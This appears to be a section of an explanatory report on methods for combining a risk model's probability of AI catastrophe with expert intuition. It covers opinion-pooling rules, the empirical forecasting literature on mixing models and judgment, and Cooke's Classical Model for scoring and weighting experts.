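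Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the evidence. If there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only rule under which the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event and the group adopts any opinion that all its members share. These conditions matter for a panel whose members expect an equal say. Fairness doesn't apply to a model and an intuition, so an expert who uses linear pooling to combine her own estimates needs a different reason.

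Linear pooling can also carry over mistakes in an expert's figures. If she gives 30% for catastrophe and, asked separately, 80% for no catastrophe, the linear pool with the model's 5% and 95% is 17.5% and 87.5%, which add up to 105%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that geometric pooling, another name for logarithmic pooling, always returns coherent figures because it rescales them to add up to 100%. But rescaling doesn't show which figure was wrong, so asking the expert again is better.

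### Allowing for a flawed model

The model-error rule of Ord and colleagues takes the risk if the model is sound and the risk if it is flawed, and weights each by the chance of that case. This gives the expert a clearer reason for choosing a weight. If she thinks the model has a 70% chance of being sound, and uses its 5% estimate for that case and her intuitive 30% for the case in which it is flawed, the result is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30%, or 12.5%.

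The arithmetic is the same as linear pooling with weights of 70% and 30%, but the 70% is now a probability that she can defend or revise. Ord and colleagues divide it into the chance that the underlying theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculations are correct. Invented figures of 90%, 80% and 97% give a product of about 70%. Even the calculations deserve some doubt, since roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

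The rule is easy to misapply because the expert has to estimate one of the two risks on the assumption that the model is flawed, and her 30% was an estimate of the overall risk. If that 30% already allowed for a 70% chance that the model is right, it implies a risk of 88% in the flawed case, since 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 88% is about 30%. Using 30% as the risk in the flawed case would then count the model twice. She should instead estimate how likely the catastrophe would seem if she learned that the model was badly wrong, but not in which direction.

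When a model's risk estimate is tiny, nearly all of the total risk comes from the case where the model is flawed. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The next table compares the rules for the expert's two estimates and for a second pair, in which the model's estimate is one in a million and her intuition is still 30%.

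| Rule | Model gives 5% | Model gives one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling, equal weights | 17.5% | 15% |
| Logarithmic pooling, equal weights | 13.1% | 0.07% |
| Model-error rule, 70% trust | 12.5% | 9% |

The model-error rule and logarithmic pooling give nearly the same result in the first column, but their results differ by a factor of more than 100 in the second. With the model-error rule, the expert could replace one in a million with one in a trillion and still get 9%. To lower that figure, the expert would have to trust the model more or lower the estimate for the case where the model is flawed.

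Arguments that a risk is tiny are sometimes flawed. In 1999, physicists estimated that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far greater than the risk it reported. Five years after the collider started running, two other researchers found a gap in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but any observer would necessarily have seen the Earth survive. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

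One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The objection is stronger when the model gives 5%. If the expert thought the most likely flaw was an exaggerated view of AI's dangers, and put the risk in the flawed case at 1%, the total would fall to 3.8%.

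A second, independent argument reduces the effect of a possible flaw in the first. If two arguments both gave 5% and each had a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 9%, and the combined estimate would be about 7.3% instead of 12.5%. Two models of AI takeover that rely on the same view of how hard alignment is would not be independent.

### Intuition as a prior or as evidence

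The expert could use one estimate as her starting point, or prior, and treat the other as evidence, instead of averaging the two. If she starts from her intuitive 30%, her odds are 3 to 7. She then asks how much more often a model like hers would give a figure as low as 5% when no catastrophe is coming than when one is. If it would do so four times as often, the odds become 3 to 28 and the probability falls to 9.7%. If the modelling method would have produced about 5% whether or not a catastrophe is coming, the result is no evidence either way and she should stay at 30%.

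She could also start from the model's 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and treat her intuition as the evidence. If people like her give figures as high as 30% twice as often before real catastrophes as before false alarms, the odds become 2 to 19, or 9.5%. If they give such figures equally often in both cases, she should stay at 5%. Whichever estimate she starts from, she needs to judge how reliable the other one is.

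Statisticians call this approach supra-Bayesian. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes one individual, real or fictitious, who updates on everyone's stated opinions as if they were data. The individual needs to know how likely each combination of opinions would be in each possible state of the world. Dietrich and List regard the approach as very natural for a committed Bayesian, but they don't see where this knowledge would come from in practice or how a group would agree on it. For AI catastrophe, the likelihood ratios of four and two above would be guesses. Seed questions are one attempt to measure an expert's reliability instead of guessing it.

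How much the sources' evidence overlaps also matters. If three experts each give 90% because of separate private evidence, and each would have given a much lower figure without it, their combined evidence supports more than 90%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling for such cases. For two sources that began with the same prior, the rule is

combined odds = (odds of *M*) × (odds of *J*) / (prior odds)

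The result for the expert's two estimates, 5% and 30%, depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1%, both are evidence of danger, and together they give 69%. A prior of 10% gives 17%. With a prior of 50%, both are evidence of safety, and together they give 2.2%.

Dietrich and List reserve this rule for sources that share no evidence beyond a common background, and logarithmic pooling for sources that interpret the same evidence differently. An expert who builds a model and then consults her intuition is close to the second case, because both estimates draw on the same papers. Someone who combines a stranger's model with her own judgment falls between the two cases, so neither formula is strictly correct.

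### What dependence does to an average

Averaging is useful because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The benefit shrinks if the errors tend to go the same way. Suppose both estimates have random errors, measured in log-odds, with the same variance *V*, and the errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is

(*V* + *V* + 2*rV*) / 4 = *V* × (1 + *r*) / 2

If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and averaging halves the variance. If *r* is 0.8, the average has 90% of the variance of a single estimate, and its typical error is only about 5% smaller. If *r* is 1, averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all.

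Averaging more estimates has limited benefit when their errors are correlated. The average of *n* estimates has variance *V* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. If *r* is 0.6, the average of ten estimates has 64% of the variance of a single estimate, and adding more can't reduce it below 60%.

Correlation between the errors of the two estimates also affects the best weights. If the errors are uncorrelated and the intuitive estimate has three times the variance of the model's, weights of 3 to 1 in favour of the model give the most precise average. But if the typical error of the intuition is twice that of the model and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the intuition is zero, because including it would add more noise than it removes.

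These formulas cover only random error, not a mistaken belief that pushes both estimates the same way. The expert also cannot measure *r* from one pair of estimates. She would need both a model-derived and an intuitive estimate for each of many questions with known answers.

### Weights for inside and outside views

The MTAIR project's software lets users see how their chosen weights affect the result. The project calls its version of Carlsmith's premises the "world model" and compares it with broader outside-view arguments. One is that by creating a second intelligent species, humanity could lose its dominant position, as other animals lost out to us. Others are that past predictions of doom have a poor record and that long-range forecasts of technology often fail.

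For these arguments, the user gives a credence from 0 (the considerations imply no risk) to 1 (they imply certain catastrophe). The software fixes the weight of the outside view at 1 and lets the user choose the weight of the world model, so a setting of 3 makes the world model count three times as much. The user can also assign separate weights to Carlsmith's reviewers and to the different outside-view arguments.

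Participants in the later workshop on the model thought its default setting gave too little weight to outside views and suggested a ratio of 1 to 1, partly because they worried that arguments about AI risk, especially about the difficulty of alignment, had not been scrutinized widely enough. If the outside view gave 30% and the world model 5%, replacing the 3 to 1 weighting in favor of the world model with equal weights would raise a linear pool from 11.3% to 17.5%. If the outside view gave 1%, the same change would lower it from 4% to 3%. More weight on outside views can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on which comparison the user finds convincing.

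The workshop had no track record from which to derive its ratio, and choosing equal weights is as much a judgment as choosing 3 to 1. The modellers doubted that anyone could merge an inside view with an outside view in any deep way. Their software is still useful because it shows the weights, so a reader who disagrees can change them and see the effect.

### Averaging across several models

An analyst can also combine several models before adding an intuitive estimate. The September 2026 workshop report by Jackson and colleagues proposes running several models with different assumptions and averaging their results, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. In Bayesian model averaging, the analyst weights each model by the probability that it is correct, and updates the weights according to how well each model predicts new data.

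In an invented example, two models give 5% and 20% for a catastrophe by 2050, and an analyst trusts them equally, so the average is 12.5%. The models also give 10% and 40% for a smaller AI disaster in the coming year. If that disaster happens, the second model will have given it four times the probability that the first did. The weights then become 20% and 80%, and the average rises to 17%, assuming neither model changes its 2050 figure. If the disaster doesn't happen that year, the weights become 60% and 40%, and the average falls to 11%.

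This works only if the models predict something that people can observe. A model that covers only human extinction keeps the weight the analyst first gave it. Ord and colleagues suggest checking models of extreme risks against smaller, more common disasters, although a model that predicts small disasters well may still be wrong about large ones. Standard model averaging also assumes that one of the models is right. To allow for all of them being flawed, the analyst has to add that case separately and estimate its risk by judgment, which means using the model-error rule again.

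Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Models can also give different estimates of a risk but support the same decision. If one predicts $10 million of annual damage and another $100 million, but both rank the same safeguard first, a company can choose that safeguard without settling which estimate is right. Jackson and colleagues leave open how to combine the outputs into a single probability for anyone who needs one. Their argument about agreement also depends on the models being fairly independent, since five models built by people who trained together and read the same papers might agree because they share a mistake.

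### Reporting belief, plausibility and ignorance

All the rules so far produce one probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The person's *belief* in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6, because at least one side has a star. Its *plausibility*, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, is 4/6, because at least two sides are blank. The difference between the two, 3/6, is ignorance. If asked for a probability, the person might reasonably say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star.

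Lohn suggests recording an expert's view of a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). He obtains a probability from them by leaving out the ignorance:

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

In one study, a group of people concerned about AI gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe. An expert who thinks the evidence is complete and points mostly to safety could give that figure by assigning 0.25 to catastrophe and 0.75 to safety, leaving 0 unassigned. An expert who knows almost nothing could also give it by assigning 0.001 to catastrophe and 0.003 to safety, leaving 0.996 unassigned, since 0.001 / 0.004 is also 25%. Belief in catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 0.1% for the second, while plausibility is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't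 tell these cases apart, and might want to pay for research in the second but not in the first.

Combining such triplets also requires choosing a rule. Suppose the model's 5% and the expert's 30% include no ignorance, so the triplets are 0.05, 0.95, 0 and 0.3, 0.7, 0. If the sources are independent, an analyst multiplies their entries. The combined weight is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, for catastrophe and 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, for safety. The remaining 0.32 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 2.2%, the same as multiplicative pooling with a prior of 50%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 1.5% and plausibility is 33.5%. But if neither source provides any evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are 0.05, 0, 0.95 and 0.3, 0, 0.7. Both rules then give a belief of 33.5% and a plausibility of 100%.

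Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such varied results is an important shortcoming. For sources that have interpreted the same evidence, he suggests a version of logarithmic pooling, which would be the better choice for one person's model and intuition. He also accepts that experts may estimate belief and plausibility less accurately than probability, because they have had less practice. He mainly wants to improve communication, and he recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This takes little effort, and the answers could help explain the gap between a model and an intuition.

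The main reply is that the triplet shows how uncertain the expert is, but somebody who has to act must still choose how to treat the gap between belief and plausibility. Suppose a precaution costs 20 units and would prevent a loss of 100, so it is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. For the triplet of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, a policymaker who acts on belief alone will refuse it, while one who uses Lohn's formula will get 25% and buy it. If the price rises to 40, the policymaker using the formula will refuse it, but one who divides the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety will get 49.9% and still buy it.

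Intervals raise the same difficulty. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single rule suits every purpose, and they describe methods that keep a range of probabilities instead of averaging them. For the original pair, the range would be 5% to 30%. This describes the disagreement more accurately than 13.1% or 17.5%, but the range includes the 20% threshold. A cautious policymaker might act on the top of the range and buy the precaution, whereas one who used either equal-weight average would not buy it.

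## Does mixing a model with judgment improve accuracy where outcomes are known?

All these rules assume that mixing a model with intuition improves an expert's estimate. Nobody can test this on AI catastrophe, but researchers have tested it on many thousands of forecasts of illness, sales, company earnings and world events. A mixed forecast is usually modestly more accurate than a typical single forecast, and the exceptions give some idea of when mixing will fail.

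### Formulas against experts

The earliest researchers compared the two methods without mixing them. The psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to the question in 1954 by arguing that even simple formulas often predict better than experts. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of turning facts about a person, such as test results and life history, into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. The methods differ in how they combine the facts, so a mechanical prediction can still use an interviewer's rating as an input.

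Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons of formulas with experts. The formula did better in 64, the experts did better in eight, and the other 64 were ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a later meta-analysis of studies of health and behaviour by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than experts' predictions on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

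In Meehl's own example of an exception, a formula predicts whether people will go to the cinema, and anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should overrule it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) adds that the formula must not already include the "broken-leg" fact, because otherwise the correction counts it twice. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies the same idea to emergency rooms, where a doctor may notice something about a patient that even a very sophisticated algorithm can't use because the hospital's data do not record it.

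### Half model, half manager

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch tried to measure how much such extra information improves forecasts, using predictions from managers and simple statistical models in five business settings. Managers look at much the same data as the model, so their forecasts overlap with the model's. To isolate a manager's intuition, an analyst can fit an equation that predicts the manager's forecasts from the model's data. The part that the equation fails to predict must reflect either real knowledge from outside that data or random error.

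Suppose the equation predicts that a manager will forecast sales of 1,000 for a certain jacket, and she forecasts 1,300. The extra 300 is her intuition. If, over many products, sales tend to exceed the model's forecast when her intuition is positive, she is using information that the model lacks. If there is no such pattern, the extra 300 is noise.

In all five settings, combining the model with the manager's judgment gave more accurate forecasts than using either alone. Blattberg and Hoch measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. The combination's R² was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better single input, a gain of 16%. This implies that R² rose from roughly 0.56 to 0.65, which would cut the unexplained variation by about a fifth. They also cross-validated their models by testing them on cases not used to fit them, so the gain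 is unlikely to come only from fitting an extra input.

They then assessed weighting the model and the manager at 50% each, which requires no fitting. Equal weights often do well because accuracy changes little near the best weights. If the manager's errors have 1.5 times the variance of the model's and the two are uncorrelated, the best weights are 60% on the model and 40% on the manager, but equal weights give an error variance only 4% higher. An analyst who estimates the weights from a few dozen past cases could easily miss the best ones by more than 10 percentage points. Equal weights do badly when one source is much worse than the other.

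Seifert and Hadida (2013) argue in *On the relative importance of linear model and human judge(s)* that research on the 50:50 rule has neglected the structure of the task, the judges' expertise and the number of judges. A panel on AI risk differs from a sales department in all three.

### How large the gains are

Blattberg and Hoch compared the mix with the better of its two inputs. Most other researchers compare it with the typical input, which is easier to beat. Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor, in *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* (1986), had people extend 68 monthly series by eye, then mixed their forecasts with those of a formula that gives recent months the most weight. The people knew nothing about the series beyond the numbers, so they could not have drawn on outside facts that the formula lacked. Mixing still improved accuracy, most of all for the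 near future and for the series that were easier to forecast.

*Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1998) reviewed 47 studies and calculated the size of several gains in accuracy from combining models with judgment.

| Forecasts averaged | Error reduction compared with the typical input |
|---|---|
| People extending 68 series by eye, and a formula | about 7% |
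| Six formulas, same 68 series | 6.1% |
| Financial analysts and formulas, earnings of 96 firms | 5.2% |
| Two formulas, same firms | 2.1% |
| Two groups of analysts, same firms | 0.6% |
| Warehouse planners and a formula, one day ahead | 15.8% |

Correlated errors can explain the earnings forecast results. Averaging two groups of analysts who follow the same companies achieves almost nothing because they make similar mistakes. Analysts and formulas make different mistakes, so averaging the two helps more. The planners had the largest gain because they knew their warehouses well and had to forecast only a day ahead. For the most erratic products, though, their judgment alone worked best.

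In the 1986 experiment, a plain average of the forecasts also did far better than letting people combine them by judgment. Other experiments suggest that this is because people give their own forecasts too much weight. They did so when they saw a statistical forecast after making their own, even if they had been told how inaccurate theirs was. A field study of US state governments found that states with a formal procedure for combining revenue forecasts were more accurate than states that weighted them subjectively.

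### Why a biased expert can still help

Averaging the two forecasts helps most when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which researchers call bracketing. If sales turn out to be 100 and the forecasts were 90 and 120, the average of 105 misses by 5, less than either forecast. If the forecasts were 110 and 120, the average of 115 misses by 15, which is worse than the first forecast but better than the second.

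*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) examines monthly sales forecasts at a Dutch-based pharmaceutical firm. Head office made forecasts with software that used only past sales, and about fifty local experts in 37 countries then made their own. For each country and each of 12 forecast horizons, the analysts tried 21 weightings, from all expert to all model. A mix was best in 89% of the 444 cases, and the best weights averaged close to 50:50. The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because the analysts chose the weights after seeing the sales, and 19 of the 21 options were mixes. At short horizons, actual sales fell between the two forecasts only about 27% of the time, while the experts moved away from the model in the wrong direction about 35% of the time. At most horizons, the best weights were closer to 50:50 in countries where sales fell between the two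 forecasts more often.

These experts also tended to forecast too high, so it is surprising that averaging their forecasts with those of an unbiased model improves accuracy. Franses (2011), in *Averaging model forecasts and expert forecasts*, explains this by treating an expert's forecast as an equation the expert follows, perhaps unknowingly, plus an intuition. If the equation accounts for most of the forecast, the expert behaves like a second model, and the average benefits from combining the two. Franses found support for this in 1,221 cases.

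Averaging can also improve accuracy when one forecast is biased, because an equal average with an unbiased forecast halves the bias. Suppose a model has no bias and random errors with a variance of 100. An expert forecasts 6 units too high on average, with random errors of variance 64, so both have a mean squared error of 100. If their random errors are unrelated, the average has a bias of 3 and a variance of 41, for a mean squared error of 50. If the model shared the expert's bias of 6, the average would keep the full bias and have a mean squared error of 77.

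### Adjusting a model's forecast by hand

Companies more often have someone adjust the model's forecast. In a survey of forecasters at 96 US corporations, about 45% said they always did this and 9% said they never did. *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?* (Legerstee, Franses and Paap, 2011) reviews field studies, most of which found that adjustments improved accuracy on average. In one, adjustments helped at three of the four companies, but upward adjustments tended to be too large. In macroeconomics, *Man vs. Model?* (1990) reports that adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions. The later record is less favourable, and van Dijk and Franses (2019) note that adjusted forecasts are often no better than the model's own.

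Adjustments are most likely to help when the expert knows of a specific event that the model doesn't include, such as a planned price change or a recent strike. They tend to do harm when the forecaster wants a particular result. In one large conglomerate, 64% of the managers surveyed believed forecasts were frequently politically motivated. Experts also adjust too much. In a study of ticket sales for 15 arts performances, they chose the right direction 12 times but adjusted the forecasts so much that accuracy did not improve on average.

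Double counting is harder to notice. Legerstee and colleagues describe an expert's forecast with the equation

expert's forecast = *α* + *β* × (model's forecast) + intuition

An expert who follows the model closely has an *α* of 0 and a *β* of 1. Earlier estimates from sales data put *β* at about 0.4 on average, so a rise of 100 in the model's forecast went with a rise of only 40 in the expert's. In a questionnaire, managers said they considered recent sales when adjusting its forecasts, although they knew the model had already used that data. Some of the evidence therefore enters the final figure twice.

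Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, found that experts who stayed closer to the model made smaller errors. That doesn't prove that staying close to the model improves accuracy, because experts would make both small adjustments and small errors on products with steady sales.

Armstrong and Collopy concluded that judgment is most useful as an input to a statistical method, less useful as a separate forecast, and least useful for revising the method's output. They suggested that experts who do make revisions should state them before seeing the forecast, but knew of no test of this. A field experiment on new music releases, *Effective judgmental forecasting in the context of fashion products*, comes fairly close to testing it. Giving managers both historical data and contextual information helped when the researchers used only the managers'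 judgments, but giving them only the contextual information was better when the researchers planned to combine those judgments with a statistical forecast. This supports having an expert write a direct estimate before opening the risk model.

### Splitting a question into parts

Armstrong and Collopy prefer to use judgment as an input to a model, as a decomposed model does. They describe a 1990 experiment in which people used a computer to estimate a series' level, trend and seasonal pattern separately. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than purely statistical ones. Another study found that experts often make arithmetic mistakes when they combine the parts themselves. Software easily prevents these mistakes.

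The conditions under which a model helps matter more than the average result. In experiments published in 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found that estimating a quantity's parts and multiplying them was more accurate than guessing the quantity directly when it was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For more familiar quantities, this method often made the answer less accurate.

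Decomposing an estimate helps largely because errors in the parts can cancel. Suppose a quantity is the product of three parts, and someone's estimate of each is equally likely to be twice or half the true value. If the errors are unrelated, the product is off by a factor of two in three cases out of four, and by a factor of eight in the fourth. Decomposing would therefore usually be more accurate than a direct guess that is off by a factor of five. But if one mistaken belief makes all three estimates too high or all three too low, the product is always off by a factor of eight.

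An AI catastrophe is extreme and uncertain, which favours decomposition. But these experiments concerned quantities such as sales and counts, and decomposition helps if people know the parts better than the whole. It isn't obvious that people know the chance of humanity failing to contain an escaped AI system any better than they know the chance of the whole catastrophe.

### People, markets and language models

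Recent studies mix language models' forecasts with those of people or prediction markets. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Averaging a forecast with a less accurate one can improve it. Suppose a market gives a 60% chance for every question in a set, but half of the events have an 80% chance and the other half 40%. A language model's forecasts distinguish the two groups but are too extreme, at 95% and 5%. The market's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.240, and the language model's is 0.273. The simple average of their forecasts scores 0.203.

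Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the weight that works best. If *d* is the language model's forecast minus the existing forecast, and *e* is the existing forecast minus the outcome, then

best weight on the language model = −(average of *d* × *e*) / (average of *d*²)

The weight is positive if the language model's forecast tends to differ from the existing forecast in the direction that corrects its errors. In the invented example the weight is 42%, which gives a score of 0.202, hardly better than the score with equal weights.

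One test used 4,974 resolved questions from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical series. The best of four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, once those forecasts were corrected for miscalibration. Yet combining the language models with the existing forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%. A smaller test on later questions showed a similar gain but was too small to rule out chance. The language models' combined weight was about 20% in the markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 3% in those with the most. These language models were far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the size of the gain may be out of date.

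Keeping the forecasts separate also mattered, because the potential gain from mixing fell by about half when the language model was given the existing forecast before making its own.

Studies conflict on whether adding an AI forecast improves on a well-informed market. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a mix of the two beat the market alone. In *ForecastGym* (2026), where lower scores are better, the market scored 0.176 and the best AI model 0.217. Giving the AI models a weight of 20% produced 0.179, and a weight of 50% produced 0.189, so every mix tested was worse than the market alone. A market price already averages many people's judgments, so another forecaster may have little to add.

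Alur and colleagues also had a language model read several forecasts and settle on a final figure. The model did substantially worse than a plain average because it gave outlying opinions too much weight. In the 1986 experiment, people who merged forecasts by judgment did worse than an average too.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining human and AI judgment on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous. In the first, a person decides with the AI's advice. In the second, a person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks any tie. The tiebreak method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they took its advice only 34% of the time, whereas the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. Some of the gain comes from using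 a second person, who was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI also explained its advice, the tiebreak method did worse than advice on a task in which people were barely better than chance.

### The conditions an AI catastrophe model lacks

Nearly all of the favourable results come from repeated cases, in which forecasters face the same kind of question dozens or thousands of times. The outcomes also become known and can be used to correct the experts or the weights. In the business studies, the model is fitted to data, so its errors have different causes from the expert's.

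A model of AI catastrophe like Carlsmith's has no past cases to be tested against, so nobody can calculate its R² or find out whether an expert's intuition explains what it misses. Nobody gets feedback on the total either, so neither the expert nor the modeller can learn whether their estimates are always too high. Tiwari and colleagues' formula for the best weight includes the outcome, and their system leaves the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have been resolved, so it would never start mixing when there are no resolved catastrophes.

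The third gap is that Carlsmith's six inputs are themselves judgments, and only the multiplication is mechanical in Meehl's sense. Mixing his result with an intuitive estimate may therefore be more like averaging two groups of financial analysts, which reduced error by 0.6%, than like averaging analysts with a formula. Models of ordinary cybercrime are easier to test because attacks recur, so analysts can eventually compare predicted losses with actual ones.

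One argument for averaging doesn't depend on a track record. The expert whose model gives 5% and whose intuition gives 30% has an average estimate of 17.5%. If the catastrophe happens, the squared errors of her two estimates are 0.90 and 0.49, which average 0.70, while the squared error of 17.5% is 0.68. If it doesn't happen, they are 0.0025 and 0.09, which average 0.046, while the squared error of 17.5% is 0.031. Either way, averaging gives a lower expected squared error than picking one of the two estimates at random. Blattberg and Hoch needed known outcomes to establish whether averaging also does better than the more accurate of the two.

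## How does performance weighting score and weight experts?

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate weights, so performance weighting relies on other questions. An analyst asks experts about quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon know, scores the answers, and gives experts with better scores more influence over the target question, which is the one the study is meant to answer. SaferAI's simulation picks each expert equally often. With performance weighting, it would pick experts with better scores more often.

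The best-known version is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, developed at Delft University of Technology. Its name comes from an analogy with classical hypothesis testing (Cooke and Goossens, 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*). The analyst treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and measures how well the true answers to the seed questions support it.

### Scoring statistical accuracy

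For every question, each expert gives three values. In the expert's view, the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the respective bins in the long run.

A rough check uses only the two outer bins, below the expert's 5% value and above the 95% value. If the expert's probabilities are right, about one true value in ten seed questions should fall in these bins. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that such an expert would still have three or more there 7% of the time, but five or more only 0.2% of the time.

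The full score uses all four bins. With *N* seeds, if *s* is the share of true answers in a bin and *p* is the expected share, the analyst calculates

2*N* × (sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*))

The sum is the relative information between the observed and expected shares. It is zero when they match and grows as they diverge. If there are many seeds and the true values fall into the bins independently with the stated probabilities, the whole expression roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a draw from this distribution is at least as large as the expert's result. A score near zero means that chance alone would rarely produce such a poor match.

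Here are two invented experts with ten seeds each:

| Bin | Expected share | Expert A: count | Expert A: *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) | Expert B: count | Expert B: *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 4 | 0.832 |
| 5% to 50% value | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 1 | −0.150 |
| 50% to 95% value | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
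| Sum | | | 0.044 | | 1.057 |
| Sum × 20 | | | 0.89 | | 21.1 |
| Statistical accuracy | | | 0.83 | | 0.0001 |

Seven of the ten true values fell outside B's ranges. Experts like B are common. About a third of the experts in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed scored below 0.0001.

A's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten seeds, because a perfect score would require four and a half answers in a bin, and counts are whole numbers. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise against reading much into differences between good scores, partly because the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with so few seeds. A third expert, C, with counts of 2, 3, 4 and 1, would differ from A by a single answer but score only 0.31.

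The score also depends on the number of seeds. With the same shares, C would score 0.07 on twenty seeds and 0.003 on forty. To compare experts from different studies fairly, Cooke's *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016) uses the smaller study's *N* for both.

### Scoring informativeness

An expert can be statistically accurate and still give ranges too wide to be useful. The second score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution over a background range. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it at both ends by 10% of its width. The software spreads each bin's probability evenly over that bin. If *r* is the fraction of the background range that a bin covers, the informativeness of one answer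 is

sum over the four bins of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*)

An expert's informativeness score is the average over the seed questions. Suppose the background range for a question runs from 4 to 76. An expert who answers 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.61 on that question, and one who answers 50, 55 and 60 scores 1.48. The true answer affects this score only if it stretches the background range, so anyone can raise their score by giving narrower ranges. The score also depends on what the other experts say and on how far the analyst extends the background range. A very long extension makes everyone look informative and hides the differences between them.

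### From scores to weights

An expert's unscaled weight is

statistical accuracy × informativeness, if statistical accuracy reaches the cut-off, and 0 otherwise

The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The next table gives the invented experts' weights before any cut-off.

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 66% |
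| B | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| C | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 34% |

B is twice as informative as A. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, describes a twofold difference as very noticeable. But it hardly helps B, because informativeness typically varies by a factor of about three within a study, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. Narrow ranges therefore can't make up for missing the true values.

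The gap between A and C is harder to defend. A gets almost twice C's weight because one true value landed in a different bin. Hanea and Nane sensibly advise against taking small differences too seriously, but the formula uses the exact scores anyway.

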